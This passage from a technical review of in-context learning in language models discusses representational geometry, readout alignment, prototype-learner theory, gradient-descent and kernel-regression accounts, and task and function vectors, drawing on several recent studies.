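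At the final token, even a couple of demonstrations gave a higher capacity than the instruction, although the instruction gave better accuracy. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that the instruction produces good readout alignment, while a few demonstrations produce good separation that the output layer fails to use. Part of the accuracy gap has a simpler explanation, which is that the instruction lists all five categories and fewer than five demonstrations cannot. A prompt with only "Joy" and "Fear" examples doesn't show that "Surprise" is an option, and Kirsanov and colleagues count an answer as wrong if any other word in the vocabulary scores higher than the right one. With exactly five demonstrations, though, the sampling method includes every category once, so missing names cannot explain the instruction's advantage there.

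Soft prompts were more accurate than demonstrations despite their lower capacity. Kirsanov and colleagues attribute this mainly to better alignment, which is plausible because the training directly rewards a high score for the correct label word. But capacity at the final token also rose substantially during training.

The finding that instructions barely reorganise the hidden states holds only for the sentence's own tokens. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) studied the final token in three language models and three models that also take images. They gave each model the same material with different instructions. In one experiment, 1,920 short stories came with a question about either the topic or the emotion. With the emotion question, the hidden states clustered more and more by emotion through the layers.

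Cheng and Kriegeskorte then asked what kind of transformation turns the hidden states for one instruction into those for the other. They fitted increasingly flexible maps, the same for every story:

- a shift
- a shift with a rotation (or reflection) and uniform scaling
- a version that also stretches individual axes
- an affine map, which can mix all the dimensions
- a small neural network

To test each map, they ran the model on new stories with the first instruction, replaced the final token's hidden state at one layer with its transformed version, and let the model continue.

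The shift accounted for the largest part of the change, and it moved the model's answers towards those for the second instruction. But neither a shift nor a rotation changes the distances between the stories. The affine map was the first to nearly reproduce the new grouping, and it improved the answers further. An instruction therefore appears to move the stories' hidden states together and also change the distances between them. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of capacities because the experiment changed the hidden states and observed the effect on the answers, although it changed them for only one token at one layer at a time.

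### Changing the labels and the examples

Most of the evidence for poor readout comes from prompts that fail. Kirsanov and colleagues consistently swapped the labels in the demonstrations, for example by labeling joyful sentences "Anger". The model then did badly whether they scored its answers by the swapped labels or the original ones. Capacity at the final token was about the same as with correct labels, so they concluded that the representation was intact and the readout was misaligned.

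That conclusion goes too far. Capacity depends only on which sentences belong together, and giving each category another's name doesn't change that. Capacity would be just as high if the model ignored the swap completely. The result shows that swapped labels don't scramble the clouds, but not at what point the model fails to connect each cloud with its new name.

Yang and colleagues replaced the labels with symbols such as @ and #, then looked at which words the output layer would associate with the main directions of variation at each layer of Llama 2 70B. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, an ordinary label word appeared at layer 24 of 80. The symbols did not appear until layer 45, and the two kinds of label then competed until the final layers. The model seems to work out the ordinary answer first and translate it into the symbol later, often incompletely.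 Something similar could explain why the swapped emotions led to low accuracy by both standards.

In Kirsanov and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, replacing category names with letters worsened the separation between categories in the representations themselves. The model needed more demonstrations, and capacity at the final token was much lower than with words. One reason may be that words such as "Joy" and "Fear" reveal that the task is about emotion, while with letters the model has to infer from the examples that topic and intent are irrelevant.

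The choice of examples strongly affects accuracy but has little effect on capacity. With five demonstrations, accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6, depending on which sentences the experimenters drew. Capacity at the final layer barely changed, and even in the worst runs it stayed well above the value for the instruction. The five best and five worst runs also had nearly identical capacities across the layers. This is Kirsanov and colleagues' best evidence that readout limits accuracy, because only the choice of examples varied.

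Even so, accuracy below 0.1 is suspiciously low, because the five categories are equally common and a model that always answered "Joy" would score 0.2. In the worst runs, the model must often have answered with words outside the five categories or confused the categories in a systematic way. Both count as poor readout in a broad sense, but if the model is answering with words outside the categories, the boundary between the emotions may still be well aligned.

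### Effects on other tasks

Because every sentence had three labels, Kirsanov and colleagues could prompt the model for one task and measure how separable the classes were for another. Demonstrations of topic classification, for example, made sentiments more separable at the sentence's tokens in the middle layers. The effect was smaller than with sentiment demonstrations but varied similarly across layers. Seeing more sentences of the same kind apparently helps the model represent several of their properties, including ones the task doesn't involve.

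At the final token, demonstrations of another task raised capacity in the earlier layers, but in the later layers capacity fell as the number of demonstrations grew. The later layers seem to lose distinctions that the answer does not need. Soft prompts reduced the separability of the other tasks' classes even more than demonstrations did.

This is good evidence that prompts change more than the orientation of the clouds, because only rotating them would leave capacity the same for every task. The prompted task differed from the others in how strongly the directions in which the clouds spread correlated with the positions of their centres. The size and dimension of individual clouds cannot explain the pattern, since extra demonstrations reduced the dimension for both the prompted task and the others.

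### Separation first, alignment later

Yang and colleagues tested seven Llama and Gemma models with between 2 and 70 billion parameters on six public datasets, usually with eight demonstrations. They followed the final token's hidden state through the layers. To measure output alignment, they applied the output layer directly to the hidden states at each layer and recorded the accuracy. For directional alignment, they used several measures. One was the share of the variance that lies along $\mathbf{u}_A - \mathbf{u}_B$. Another was the gap between the class averages in that direction relative to the spread within the classes,

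$$\frac{\mathbf{d}\cdot(\boldsymbol{\mu}_A - \boldsymbol{\mu}_B)}{\sigma_{\mathbf{d}}}, \qquad \mathbf{d} = \frac{\mathbf{u}_A - \mathbf{u}_B}{\lVert \mathbf{u}_A - \mathbf{u}_B \rVert},$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}_A$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_B$ are the averages and $\sigma_{\mathbf{d}}$ is the pooled standard deviation along $\mathbf{d}$.

With demonstrations in the prompt, separability rose quickly in the early layers and then levelled off. Alignment was low at first and rose sharply once separability had stopped growing. The participation ratio rose and then fell, as the hidden states concentrated along fewer directions. Without demonstrations, the participation ratio kept rising and alignment improved much less. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, the change was abrupt in Llama 2 70B. At layer 20 the main directions of variation corresponded to irrelevant words, but at layer 21 one of them corresponded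 to the word "negative".

Separability was almost as high without demonstrations as with them, although accuracy differed by about 80 percentage points. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 4 to 24 improved alignment and accuracy but also left separability nearly unchanged. The same happened when Yang and colleagues chose demonstrations that resembled the test input instead of drawing them at random.

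They traced the two stages to two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. An induction head looks for earlier occurrences of the current token and attends to what followed them. At the final colon of a prompt, it attends to the labels that followed the earlier colons and copies information from them. Switching off the 10% of heads that most strongly showed one of these patterns had the following effects in Llama 2 70B:

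| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Main effect on the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.57% | – |
| Random heads | 79.13% | Negligible |
| Previous-token heads | 33.11% | Lower separability |
| Induction heads | 2.50% | Lower alignment, with separability largely intact |

The effect of the induction heads depends on whether there is a label to copy. Yang and colleagues also asked models for the professions of famous people, using four demonstrations that never included the correct profession. Here, switching off the previous-token heads reduced accuracy more than switching off the induction heads. Switching off the previous-token heads also reduced separability and alignment in prompts without demonstrations, so these heads are not specific to in-context learning.

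Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, found the same order in Llama 3. They used SST-2, AG News and TREC, the last two of which Kirsanov and colleagues had also used as checks. Separability peaked in the early-to-middle layers, and alignment, measured as the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the correct label's output vector, rose only in the final layers. This supports the two-stage pattern, but the order alone does not establish that demonstrations improve accuracy mainly through alignment.

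### Does high capacity with low accuracy mean poor readout?

The two main studies agree that accuracy can change greatly while separability stays nearly the same. However, Kirsanov and colleagues found that demonstrations clearly increase separability at the final token compared with the bare sentence, while Yang and colleagues found only a small increase. The choice of measure probably explains much of this difference, since capacity can keep rising after a probe's accuracy has levelled off. The tasks also differed, and telling five emotions apart in sentences that don't name them may leave more room for improvement than telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

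Kirsanov and colleagues inferred poor readout from the gap between capacity and accuracy, and left a comparison with independently trained classifiers to future work. Yang and colleagues trained such classifiers, in the form of linear probes, and tested them on new inputs. The probes did nearly as well without demonstrations as with them, so the hidden states must already have contained the classes in a form that a linear readout could use.

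But it is less clear what the demonstrations fixed. Without them, Llama 3 8B answered only 0.30% of the inputs correctly, against 76.20% with eight demonstrations, and Llama 2 7B and 13B had similarly low scores. Every task had between two and six possible labels, so random guessing would do far better than 0.30%. The models were almost never producing the expected words. After "Sentiment:", a model might continue with a capitalised "Positive" or begin a new sentence, and either would presumably count as an error. Much of the gain could therefore come from learning which words to answer with, as Min and colleagues' experiments with random labels would suggest. The 2.50% accuracy without induction heads could likewise come from a failure to produce the expected words, since Yang and colleagues identified these heads by how much they attend to the labels in the demonstrations.

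Learning the vocabulary does not explain all of the improvement, because the measures of directional alignment involve only the label words and also improved. The gains between 4 and 24 demonstrations are also harder to explain this way, since four demonstrations already reveal most or all of the labels in most of these tasks. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues kept only the ten main directions of variation in the hidden states before applying the output layer to them. Accuracy rose by more than 10% in some layers, mostly just after alignment had begun to improve. The simplified hidden states contained no new information, so the output layer must have been failing to use some of the information in the original states.

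A direct test would hold the hidden states fixed and vary the readout. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) does this for models at different stages of training, by decoding the same hidden states with output layers from other stages and comparing the results with a linear probe. A similar test could show what goes wrong in the failed runs with five demonstrations. Researchers could train a classifier on some of the hidden states from a failed run, test it on the rest, and compare its accuracy with the model's when the model is restricted to the five category words. If the classifier did well and the restricted model did badly, the boundaries would be misaligned. If both did well, the model would have been answering with words outside the five categories.

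Most of the evidence so far comes from classification tasks with labels that the experimenters could score by a single token. Kirsanov and colleagues repeated their main experiments on two existing datasets, AG News and TREC, and with Gemma 2 2B, but their tests of one task's effect on another relied on sentences that a language model had written for the study. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) offers a hint of a similar pattern outside classification. Its prompts contained random walks on a graph, and extra demonstrations hardly changed how the representations of the words in the walk were arranged but brought those of the words in the instruction closer to that arrangement.

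## Why are some tasks easier to learn from examples than others?

A model may learn one way of sorting sentences from a few demonstrations, yet fail to learn another way of sorting the same sentences from hundreds. The reason is hard to find by comparing familiar tasks, because they differ in many ways and the model may already know some of them from training. Xiong and colleagues therefore created their own tasks from the model's hidden states. All the tasks for a dataset use the same sentences and differ only in how a sentence's hidden states determine its label.

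### Labels from the model's own hidden states

Xiong and colleagues represented each sentence as a vector $\mathbf{h}$, the average of its tokens' hidden states at one layer. Each task is a direction $\mathbf{w}$, and a sentence's label is 1 if $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} > 0$ and 0 otherwise. Seven of the eight directions were principal components (PCs) 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512. The sentences vary most along PC1 and very little along PC512. Since the vectors were centred, each of these components splits the sentences into two classes of roughly equal size. The eighth came from logistic regression, a linear classifier trained to predict the dataset's own labels.

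The main dataset, ETHICS-commonsense, contains moral judgements about everyday actions. The experiments tested eight instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on this dataset, and one of them, Qwen3 4B, on four others: ETHICS-justice, film reviews (SST-2), grammatical and ungrammatical sentences (CoLA), and true and false political claims (LIAR). The labels came from five layers spread evenly through each model, which gave 40 tasks per dataset for each model.

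The prompt described the model as a human subject in a neurofeedback experiment, and the score after each sentence as a reflection of its neural activation. It then listed 500 sentences, each followed by a score of 0 or 1. Before each score appeared, the researchers recorded whether the model gave 0 or 1 the higher probability, so one prompt tests the model with anywhere from 0 to 499 examples. Each task had 100 sequences, and each sequence was run again with all its scores swapped, for 200 trials. A model that ignored the scores would give the same answers in both versions and be right about each sentence in exactly one of them, so any average accuracy above 50% must come from the examples.

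Accuracy rose with the number of examples, but faster and further for some directions than for others. The models did well on the logistic-regression direction and on PCs 1, 2, 4 and 8, and much worse on PCs 32, 128 and 512. The same pattern appeared for labels from all five layers and across the five datasets.

### How the clouds change

Xiong and colleagues then measured how the two classes were arranged at the final layer as examples accumulated. Besides capacity, radius and dimension, they used a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the distance between the classes with the spread that could cause them to be confused.

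| Measure | Easy directions | Hard directions | Correlation with accuracy, eight models | Correlation with accuracy, five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Rises | Stays low | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Radius | Falls | Little change or a slight rise | −0.78 | −0.55 |
| Dimension | Falls | Little change or a slight rise | −0.87 | −0.58 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Rises sharply | Stays near zero | 0.71 | 0.34 |

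These are not four independent findings. For clouds with many dimensions, according to Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, capacity is approximately

$$\alpha \approx \frac{1 + R^{-2}}{D}.$$

If the radius and dimension fall, capacity has to rise. For example, a radius of 2 and a dimension of 60 give a capacity of 0.021, while a radius of 1.5 and a dimension of 40 give 0.036. All these values are within the ranges that Xiong and colleagues report.

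The correlations are hard to interpret. Each data point is one combination of model, direction, layer and number of examples, so a single learning curve supplies many points. If accuracy and capacity both rise as the prompt gets longer, they will correlate along the curve even if neither affects the other. Neighbouring points on a curve are also far from independent, so the reported p-values below 0.001 add little evidence.

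Prompt length alone cannot explain the changes in accuracy and geometry, though. The prompts for PC512 are just as long as those for PC1, yet neither accuracy nor geometry changes much for PC512. Something about the task must affect both. But the eight directions fall into an easy group and a hard group, so any measure that distinguishes the two groups will correlate strongly with accuracy. A more informative test would fix the task and the number of examples, and check whether the models with higher capacity are also more accurate. Another good test would check whether the geometry after 50 examples predicts accuracy after 200.

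The correlations are also much weaker across datasets. Capacity accounts for 69% of the variance in accuracy in the comparison of eight models ($0.83^2$) but only 27% in the comparison of five datasets ($0.52^2$). Even a perfect correlation would not show that separation causes success. Once a model has computed a sentence's label, it may well represent that label, which would move the two clouds apart.

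### A theory of learning from a few examples

The signal-to-noise ratio comes from a theory in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2022), which uses geometry to predict how accurately a prototype learner can distinguish two new categories. This learner averages the examples of each category and assigns a new item to the category whose average is nearer. The examples determine the averages but don't change the representations.

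The learner was tested on features from ResNet50, an image classifier trained on 1,000 categories, using 1,000 other categories that the network had never seen. Its average accuracy across all pairs of new categories was 92.0% with one example of each category and 98.6% with five. With raw pixels or an untrained network, it scored only about 50 to 65%.

For $m$ examples per category, the theory predicts that the learner classifies new items from category $a$ correctly with probability $\Phi(\mathrm{SNR}_a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the main terms of the ratio are

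$$\mathrm{SNR}_a = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{S + (R_b^2/R_a^2 - 1)/m}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{D_a m} + \dfrac{O_b}{m} + O_a}}.$$

Here $R_a^2$ is the variance of category $a$ summed over all directions, and $S$ is the squared distance between the two centres divided by $R_a^2$. $D_a$ is the participation ratio, and $O_a$ and $O_b$ measure how much each cloud spreads along the line between the centres. The term with $R_b^2/R_a^2$ is a bias that fades as examples accumulate. If cloud $a$ is larger, the learner tends to assign its items to $b$. The full formula also includes a penalty for clouds that spread in the same directions.

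Suppose the clouds are equally large, $S$ is 0.5, both overlaps are 0.005 and the dimension is 50. With one example per class, the ratio is $0.25/\sqrt{0.02 + 0.005 + 0.005} = 1.44$, which gives an accuracy of 93%. With five examples per class, the ratio rises to $0.25/\sqrt{0.004 + 0.001 + 0.005} = 2.5$ and the accuracy to 99.4%. The table repeats the calculation for clouds with 10 dimensions.

| Dimension | 1 example per class | 5 examples per class | Unlimited examples |
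|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| 10 | 77% | 94% | 99.98% |

More dimensions help because the learner compares a new item with very few stored ones, and each stored item deviates randomly from its category's centre. In a few dimensions, the deviations of two items often point in similar or opposite directions, so the distance between them varies widely. In many dimensions, the deviations are nearly at right angles, so the distance is predictable. Averaging over more examples removes the same noise, so the advantage disappears when there are many examples. The term $O_a$ remains because it comes from variation among the new items.

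The theory also predicts the accuracy of prototype learners that use brain recordings. Sorscher and colleagues confirmed this with 168 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, where the learner scored 84% with five examples. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, confirmed it with brain scans of eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* applies the theory to Llama 3 8B and reports that some geometric properties and their changes across layers are unique to language models.

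### Why PC512 is harder than PC1

A prototype learner would find the same tasks hard as the language models did. Suppose the sentences form a Gaussian cloud, and their labels depend on a component that carries a share $f$ of the total variance. The squared distance between the class centres is then $8f/\pi$ of the total variance, so the classes are close together if $f$ is small. The other directions are the same for both classes and contribute only noise. For a cloud with participation ratio $D$, the learner's accuracy is roughly

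$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(2f\sqrt{\frac{Dm}{\pi}}\right).$$

This is a calculation for an idealised case and not a published result. With a participation ratio of 20, it gives:

| Share of variance | 25 examples per class | 250 examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 96% |
| 1% | 58% | 71% |
| 0.1% | 51% | 53% |

Reaching the same accuracy on a component with a tenth of the variance takes a hundred times as many examples. PC512 can account for at most 1/512 of the variance, or 0.2%, because the 511 components before it each account for at least as much. A prototype learner would therefore perform close to chance on PC512 even with the longest prompts, which have about 250 examples per class.

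The examples contain enough information to solve the task. A learner that knew the labels came from one of 4,096 principal components, with either side labelled 1, would have 8,192 possibilities. Each example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so about 13 examples would nearly be enough. PC512 is hard for learners that judge sentences by overall similarity, because two sentences can be similar overall and still fall on opposite sides of it.

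Variance is probably not the only factor. The logistic-regression direction was easy to learn, although the sentences may not vary much along it. Its labels approximate the dataset's own labels, such as moral judgements, which the models may know from training. Labels from the later components may also be unreliable, because Xiong and colleagues assigned them before assembling the long prompts. The hundreds of earlier sentences in a prompt can shift a sentence's hidden states, and along a direction with little variance, even a small shift could move the sentence across the boundary between labels. Tasks based on random directions, which Xiong and colleagues suggest for future work, would help separate the effect of variance from these other factors.

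### Does a higher dimension help or hurt?

A higher dimension improves accuracy in the few-shot formula, but in Xiong and colleagues' experiments it was associated with failure, and the correlation of −0.87 was the strongest of the four. Li and colleagues note the same contrast between the theories of few-shot learning and capacity. Capacity requires a boundary that keeps every point of a cloud on one side, whereas a prototype learner only has to estimate the centres and classify most new items correctly.

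The correlation also uses the anchor dimension, while the few-shot formula uses the participation ratio. Even with the same measure, the benefit of a high dimension would be negligible for most of the prompts Xiong and colleagues tested. With a dimension of 50 and 250 examples per class, the term $1/(D_a m)$ is 0.00008. When they computed the signal-to-noise ratio, they set $m$ to 1 at every point in the prompt, however many examples the model had seen. Their ratio therefore describes how well a new one-shot learner would do with the current representations, and does not predict the language model's accuracy. Averaged over eight models, the ratio peaked at around 0.3, which corresponds to 62% accuracy for such a learner.

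The formula also describes the effect of changing the dimension alone, but in practice other quantities usually change too. Sorscher and colleagues found that in the last layers of image classifiers, the distance between categories grew while the dimension fell. St-Yves and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between distance and dimension across regions of the human visual cortex and across the layers of artificial networks. In the worked case with 50 dimensions, halving the dimension would lower accuracy by itself, but if $S$ and the overlaps also double, one-shot accuracy rises from 93% to 98%.

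A low dimension may also be a result of learning. All the tasks for a given dataset and layer divide the same cloud of sentences, and splitting it in half along one direction hardly changes how many dimensions each half fills. The classes for PC1 and PC512 must therefore have had similar participation ratios at the layer that supplied the labels. The difference at the final layer emerged as the model processed the examples, so it is a poor explanation of why one task was easier to begin with.

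### Do models compare sentences with class averages?

Xiong and colleagues also asked which simple learning rule best matches the models' answers. They gave six learners the final-layer representations of the same sentences, in the same order.

| Learner | What it keeps | How it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | The average of each class | Chooses the nearer average |
| Exemplar | Every example | Chooses the class with the greater total similarity |
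| Nearest neighbour | Every example | Copies the label of the closest one |
| Online gradient descent | The weights of a linear classifier | Applies the weights, then adjusts them in proportion to its error |
| Bayesian class means | An estimate of each class average and its uncertainty | Chooses the nearer average, allowing for uncertainty and class frequency |
| Kalman filter | The weights of a linear classifier and their uncertainty | Applies the weights, then adjusts them most where they are uncertain |

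The prototype learner predicted the language models' answers best, both across the eight models and across the five datasets. But none of the six learners predicted as many as 80% of the answers, and guessing would get about half of them right. Their accuracy may be limited partly because the average includes tasks the language models failed to learn, where their answers were probably close to random.

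Using the same representations, some of the other learners solved the tasks more accurately than the language models. The models therefore did not use all the available information, much like a prototype learner. Sorscher and colleagues showed that prototype learning is almost as accurate as the best linear method with a few examples but less accurate with many, because it ignores how each cloud of points spreads around its average.

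But the final-layer representations already reflect the examples earlier in the prompt. For the easy tasks, the model had separated the classes before any of the six learners received the representations. A good fit by the prototype learner therefore describes how the answers relate to the reorganised representations, but not how the model reorganised them.

### When gradient descent and prototypes coincide

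According to an older account, transformers learn in context by gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In a simple case, it gives the same answers as comparing class averages.

Take a linear classifier that predicts the sign of $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$. There are $n$ examples $\mathbf{x}_i$ with labels $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, half of each, and the loss is the squared error $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (y_i - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_i)^2$. If the weights start at zero, the gradient is $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i\mathbf{x}_i$, and one step of size $\eta$ gives

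$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\mathbf{x}_i = \frac{\eta}{2}\,(\boldsymbol{\mu}_+ - \boldsymbol{\mu}_-),$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}_+$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_-$ are the class averages. The weights point from one average to the other. A prototype learner chooses $+1$ when

$$(\boldsymbol{\mu}_+ - \boldsymbol{\mu}_-)\cdot\mathbf{x} > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}_+\rVert^2 - \lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}_-\rVert^2\right).$$

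The two rules agree on every input if the averages are equally far from the origin. Centring the examples guarantees this when the classes are balanced, because each average is then the negative of the other. Logistic loss gives the same direction with a smaller step.

The prototype learner and a single gradient step can produce different boundaries if the examples are not centred. On a line with class averages at 1 and 3, the prototype learner puts its boundary at 2, while the gradient step puts it at 0. The boundaries can also differ if one class has more examples, because each example adds to the gradient and the larger class therefore has more effect on the weights.

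Further steps cause a more important difference. Let $\lambda_k$ be the average squared value of the examples along their $k$-th principal component, and $b_k$ half the difference between the class averages along it. After $t$ steps, the weight along that component is

$$w_k = b_k\,\frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda_k)^t}{\lambda_k}.$$

After one step, this is $\eta b_k$, the prototype rule. After many small steps, it approaches $b_k/\lambda_k$, which gives extra weight to directions with little variance. With enough examples, a learner that takes many steps could therefore learn PC512, where a prototype learner would stay near chance. The language models fail on PC512, which is a reason to doubt that they take the equivalent of many steps on these tasks.

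The poorer fit of online gradient descent may not settle the matter in favour of prototypes, because the step sizes tested were large. Xiong and colleagues used step sizes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and scaled each vector so that its squared length equals its number of entries. For vectors with 4,096 entries, one update with the smallest step moves the classifier's log-odds for that example by about 410, while log-odds of 5 already mean 99% confidence. The learner is therefore almost certain of its answers from the start and then learns mainly from its mistakes. Much smaller steps would have kept it closer to the class averages. The comparison is therefore evidence against this error-driven version, not against gradient descent in general.

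The idea that transformers learn this way became prominent with Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. The classifier's score after one step is

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}),$$

which adds up the labels of the examples, weighted by how similar each example is to the new input. An attention head without the softmax can compute exactly this sum. The model can therefore produce the result of a gradient step without changing any of its own weights.

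Xiong and colleagues object that most of the evidence for accounts like the gradient-descent one comes from small transformers trained on artificial tasks. This evidence shows what the architecture can do after suitable training, but a pretrained language model may do something different with ordinary text. They make the same objection to accounts based on Bayesian inference and other statistical procedures. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the gradient-descent account is false.

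### Attention as kernel regression

Standard attention does have a softmax, and this leads to another classical method. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, studied prompts that contain inputs $\mathbf{x}_i$ with the values $f(\mathbf{x}_i)$ of an unknown function, followed by a new input $\mathbf{x}$. Kernel regression estimates the new value as a weighted average of the known ones, with more weight for nearby inputs:

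$$\hat{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\sum_i e^{-\lVert\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_i\rVert^2/h^2} f(\mathbf{x}_i)}{\sum_i e^{-\lVert\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_i\rVert^2/h^2}}.$$

The bandwidth $h$ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. A softmax also exponentiates a set of scores and divides by their sum, so attention produces these weights if its scores are the negative squared distances divided by $h^2$. Shen and colleagues constructed a transformer that matches kernel regression exactly. Its earlier layers compute the distances, and its final attention layer takes the weighted average. They also trained transformers on regression tasks with prompts of 8, 16 and 32 examples, and found that the attention scores in the last layer correlated strongly with the Gaussian kernel.

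They then derived how the error depends on the geometry of the inputs. Suppose the inputs lie on a smooth $d$-dimensional surface in a space of $D$ dimensions, as a curved sheet does in a room with $d = 2$ and $D = 3$. The function must not change too abruptly, so that nearby inputs have similar values: $|f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}')|$ is at most a constant times the distance along the surface to the power $\alpha$, with $0 < \alpha \le 1$. After enough training tasks, the squared error falls with the number of examples $n$ at least as fast as

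$$n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Only the dimension of the surface appears in the exponent. With $\alpha = 1$, halving this bound takes 4 times as many examples on a two-dimensional surface and 64 times as many on a ten-dimensional one. On a hundred-dimensional surface, it would take about $2 \times 10^{15}$ times as many. No method can achieve a better rate for all such functions.

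The surrounding space still matters during training. The bound requires the number of training tasks to grow roughly as $D^6$ for the prompt's length to be the main limit on accuracy, so doubling $D$ requires about 64 times as many tasks. The objection to the gradient-descent account also applies here. The transformers in the theory and the experiments learn regression directly, and in the theory every attention layer except the last replaces the softmax with another function.

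The theory cannot directly explain why PC1 is easier than PC512, because both tasks use the same sentences and the same surface. The labels also jump from 0 to 1, which the smoothness condition excludes. But kernel regression relies on nearby inputs having similar values, and this is much less true for PC512. Two similar sentences usually have the same PC1 label but can easily have different PC512 labels. Kernel regression, prototype learning and a single gradient step would therefore all do poorly on PC512, so we cannot tell which of these methods the models resemble from their difficulty with it.

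The bandwidth connects several of the learners. If it is very small, nearly all the weight goes to the closest example, as in the nearest-neighbour learner. If it is very large and the inputs have equal length, the weights are almost a linear function of similarity. With balanced labels of $+1$ and $-1$, the estimate is then approximately

$$\hat{f}(\mathbf{x}) \approx \frac{(\boldsymbol{\mu}_+ - \boldsymbol{\mu}_-)\cdot\mathbf{x}}{h^2},$$

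which has the same sign as the score after one gradient step. The exemplar learner in the comparison by Xiong and colleagues had a large, fixed bandwidth. For two stored examples whose cosine similarities to the new sentence were 0.2 and −0.2, the weights would differ by a factor of only 2.2. That learner was probably close to a prototype learner with an added preference for the more frequent class. Its poorer fit is therefore weak evidence that the language models store averages rather than individual examples.

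Tasks with a curved boundary would distinguish these accounts more clearly. If one class forms a ring around the other, the two classes have the same average, so a prototype learner or a single gradient step on the original representations would do no better than chance. Kernel regression with a moderate bandwidth could still solve the task. Xiong and colleagues used only tasks with flat boundaries, and they say that nonlinear ones still need to be studied.

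## How does a model represent the task it has inferred?

Attention lets a model summarise a task it has inferred from demonstrations in a single hidden state, or go back to the demonstrations at every layer as it processes the new input. For simple tasks, that one vector is often enough. When researchers copy it into a prompt that has no demonstrations, the model usually still performs the task.

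### Moving a task between prompts

Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a capable model answers "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether the hidden state at the last arrow contains the rule separately from the word "Corn". A hidden state recorded with "Corn" could already contain the answer, so they ended the prompt with a different word, such as "Plum →". They recorded the last arrow's hidden state at a middle layer and called it the task vector. They then ran the model on "Corn →" without the examples, replacing the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the task vector.

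The experiment covered 18 tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With a task vector, the models kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with demonstrations. Without a vector or demonstrations, they reached only 10 to 20%. The vector could also override demonstrations. When the prompt showed verbs with their past tense and the vector came from a prompt about "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other such conflicts, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time.

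Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from attention heads. For each head in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they averaged the head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the labels in the demonstrations, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output with its average. If the correct answer became more probable, that head was carrying information about the task. They chose the ten heads with the largest effect, out of 448, and added up their averages:

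$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{task}} = \sum_{\text{ten heads}} \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{head}}^{\,\text{task}}$$

This sum is the function vector. Todd and colleagues added it to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the layers, and compared it with a simpler vector, the average hidden state. The accuracies below are averages over six tasks, using only inputs that the model answers correctly when given ten demonstrations.

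| Prompt for GPT-J | Nothing added | Average hidden state added | Function vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input only | 5.5% | 9.5% | 57.5% |
| Demonstrations with shuffled labels | 39.1% | 79.5% | 90.8% |

The second row is more informative. The experiments on readout alignment suggested that a model can gain a lot just from learning which words to answer with. Shuffled demonstrations already show the model those words, so most of the rise from 39.1% to 90.8% must come from the rule that connects inputs to answers.

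Function vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed the prompt "The word "x", means", with various words in place of x, with an antonym 1.5% of the time by itself and 55.2% of the time with the antonym vector added. The effect fell sharply when Todd and colleagues added the vector in late layers. The vector therefore seems to start a computation that later layers carry out, since no fixed vector could point to the antonym of every word.

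Later work found limits to task vectors. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the vectors that arise naturally as often weak and mixed up with the input, and proposes a training method to strengthen them. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conjectured that a task vector acts like a single demonstration blended from the originals. In attention without a softmax, if the only demonstration pairs the vector $\mathbf{x}_1$ with $\mathbf{y}_1$, the prediction for a new input $\mathbf{x}$ is $(\mathbf{x}_1\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{y}_1$, which is always a multiple of $\mathbf{y}_1$. A rule that sends inputs in many independent directions, called a high-rank mapping, therefore needs more than one demonstration. Dong and colleagues predicted that task vectors would fail on such rules and confirmed this in practical language models.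 They suggest inserting several vectors instead of one.

### Weighing candidate tasks

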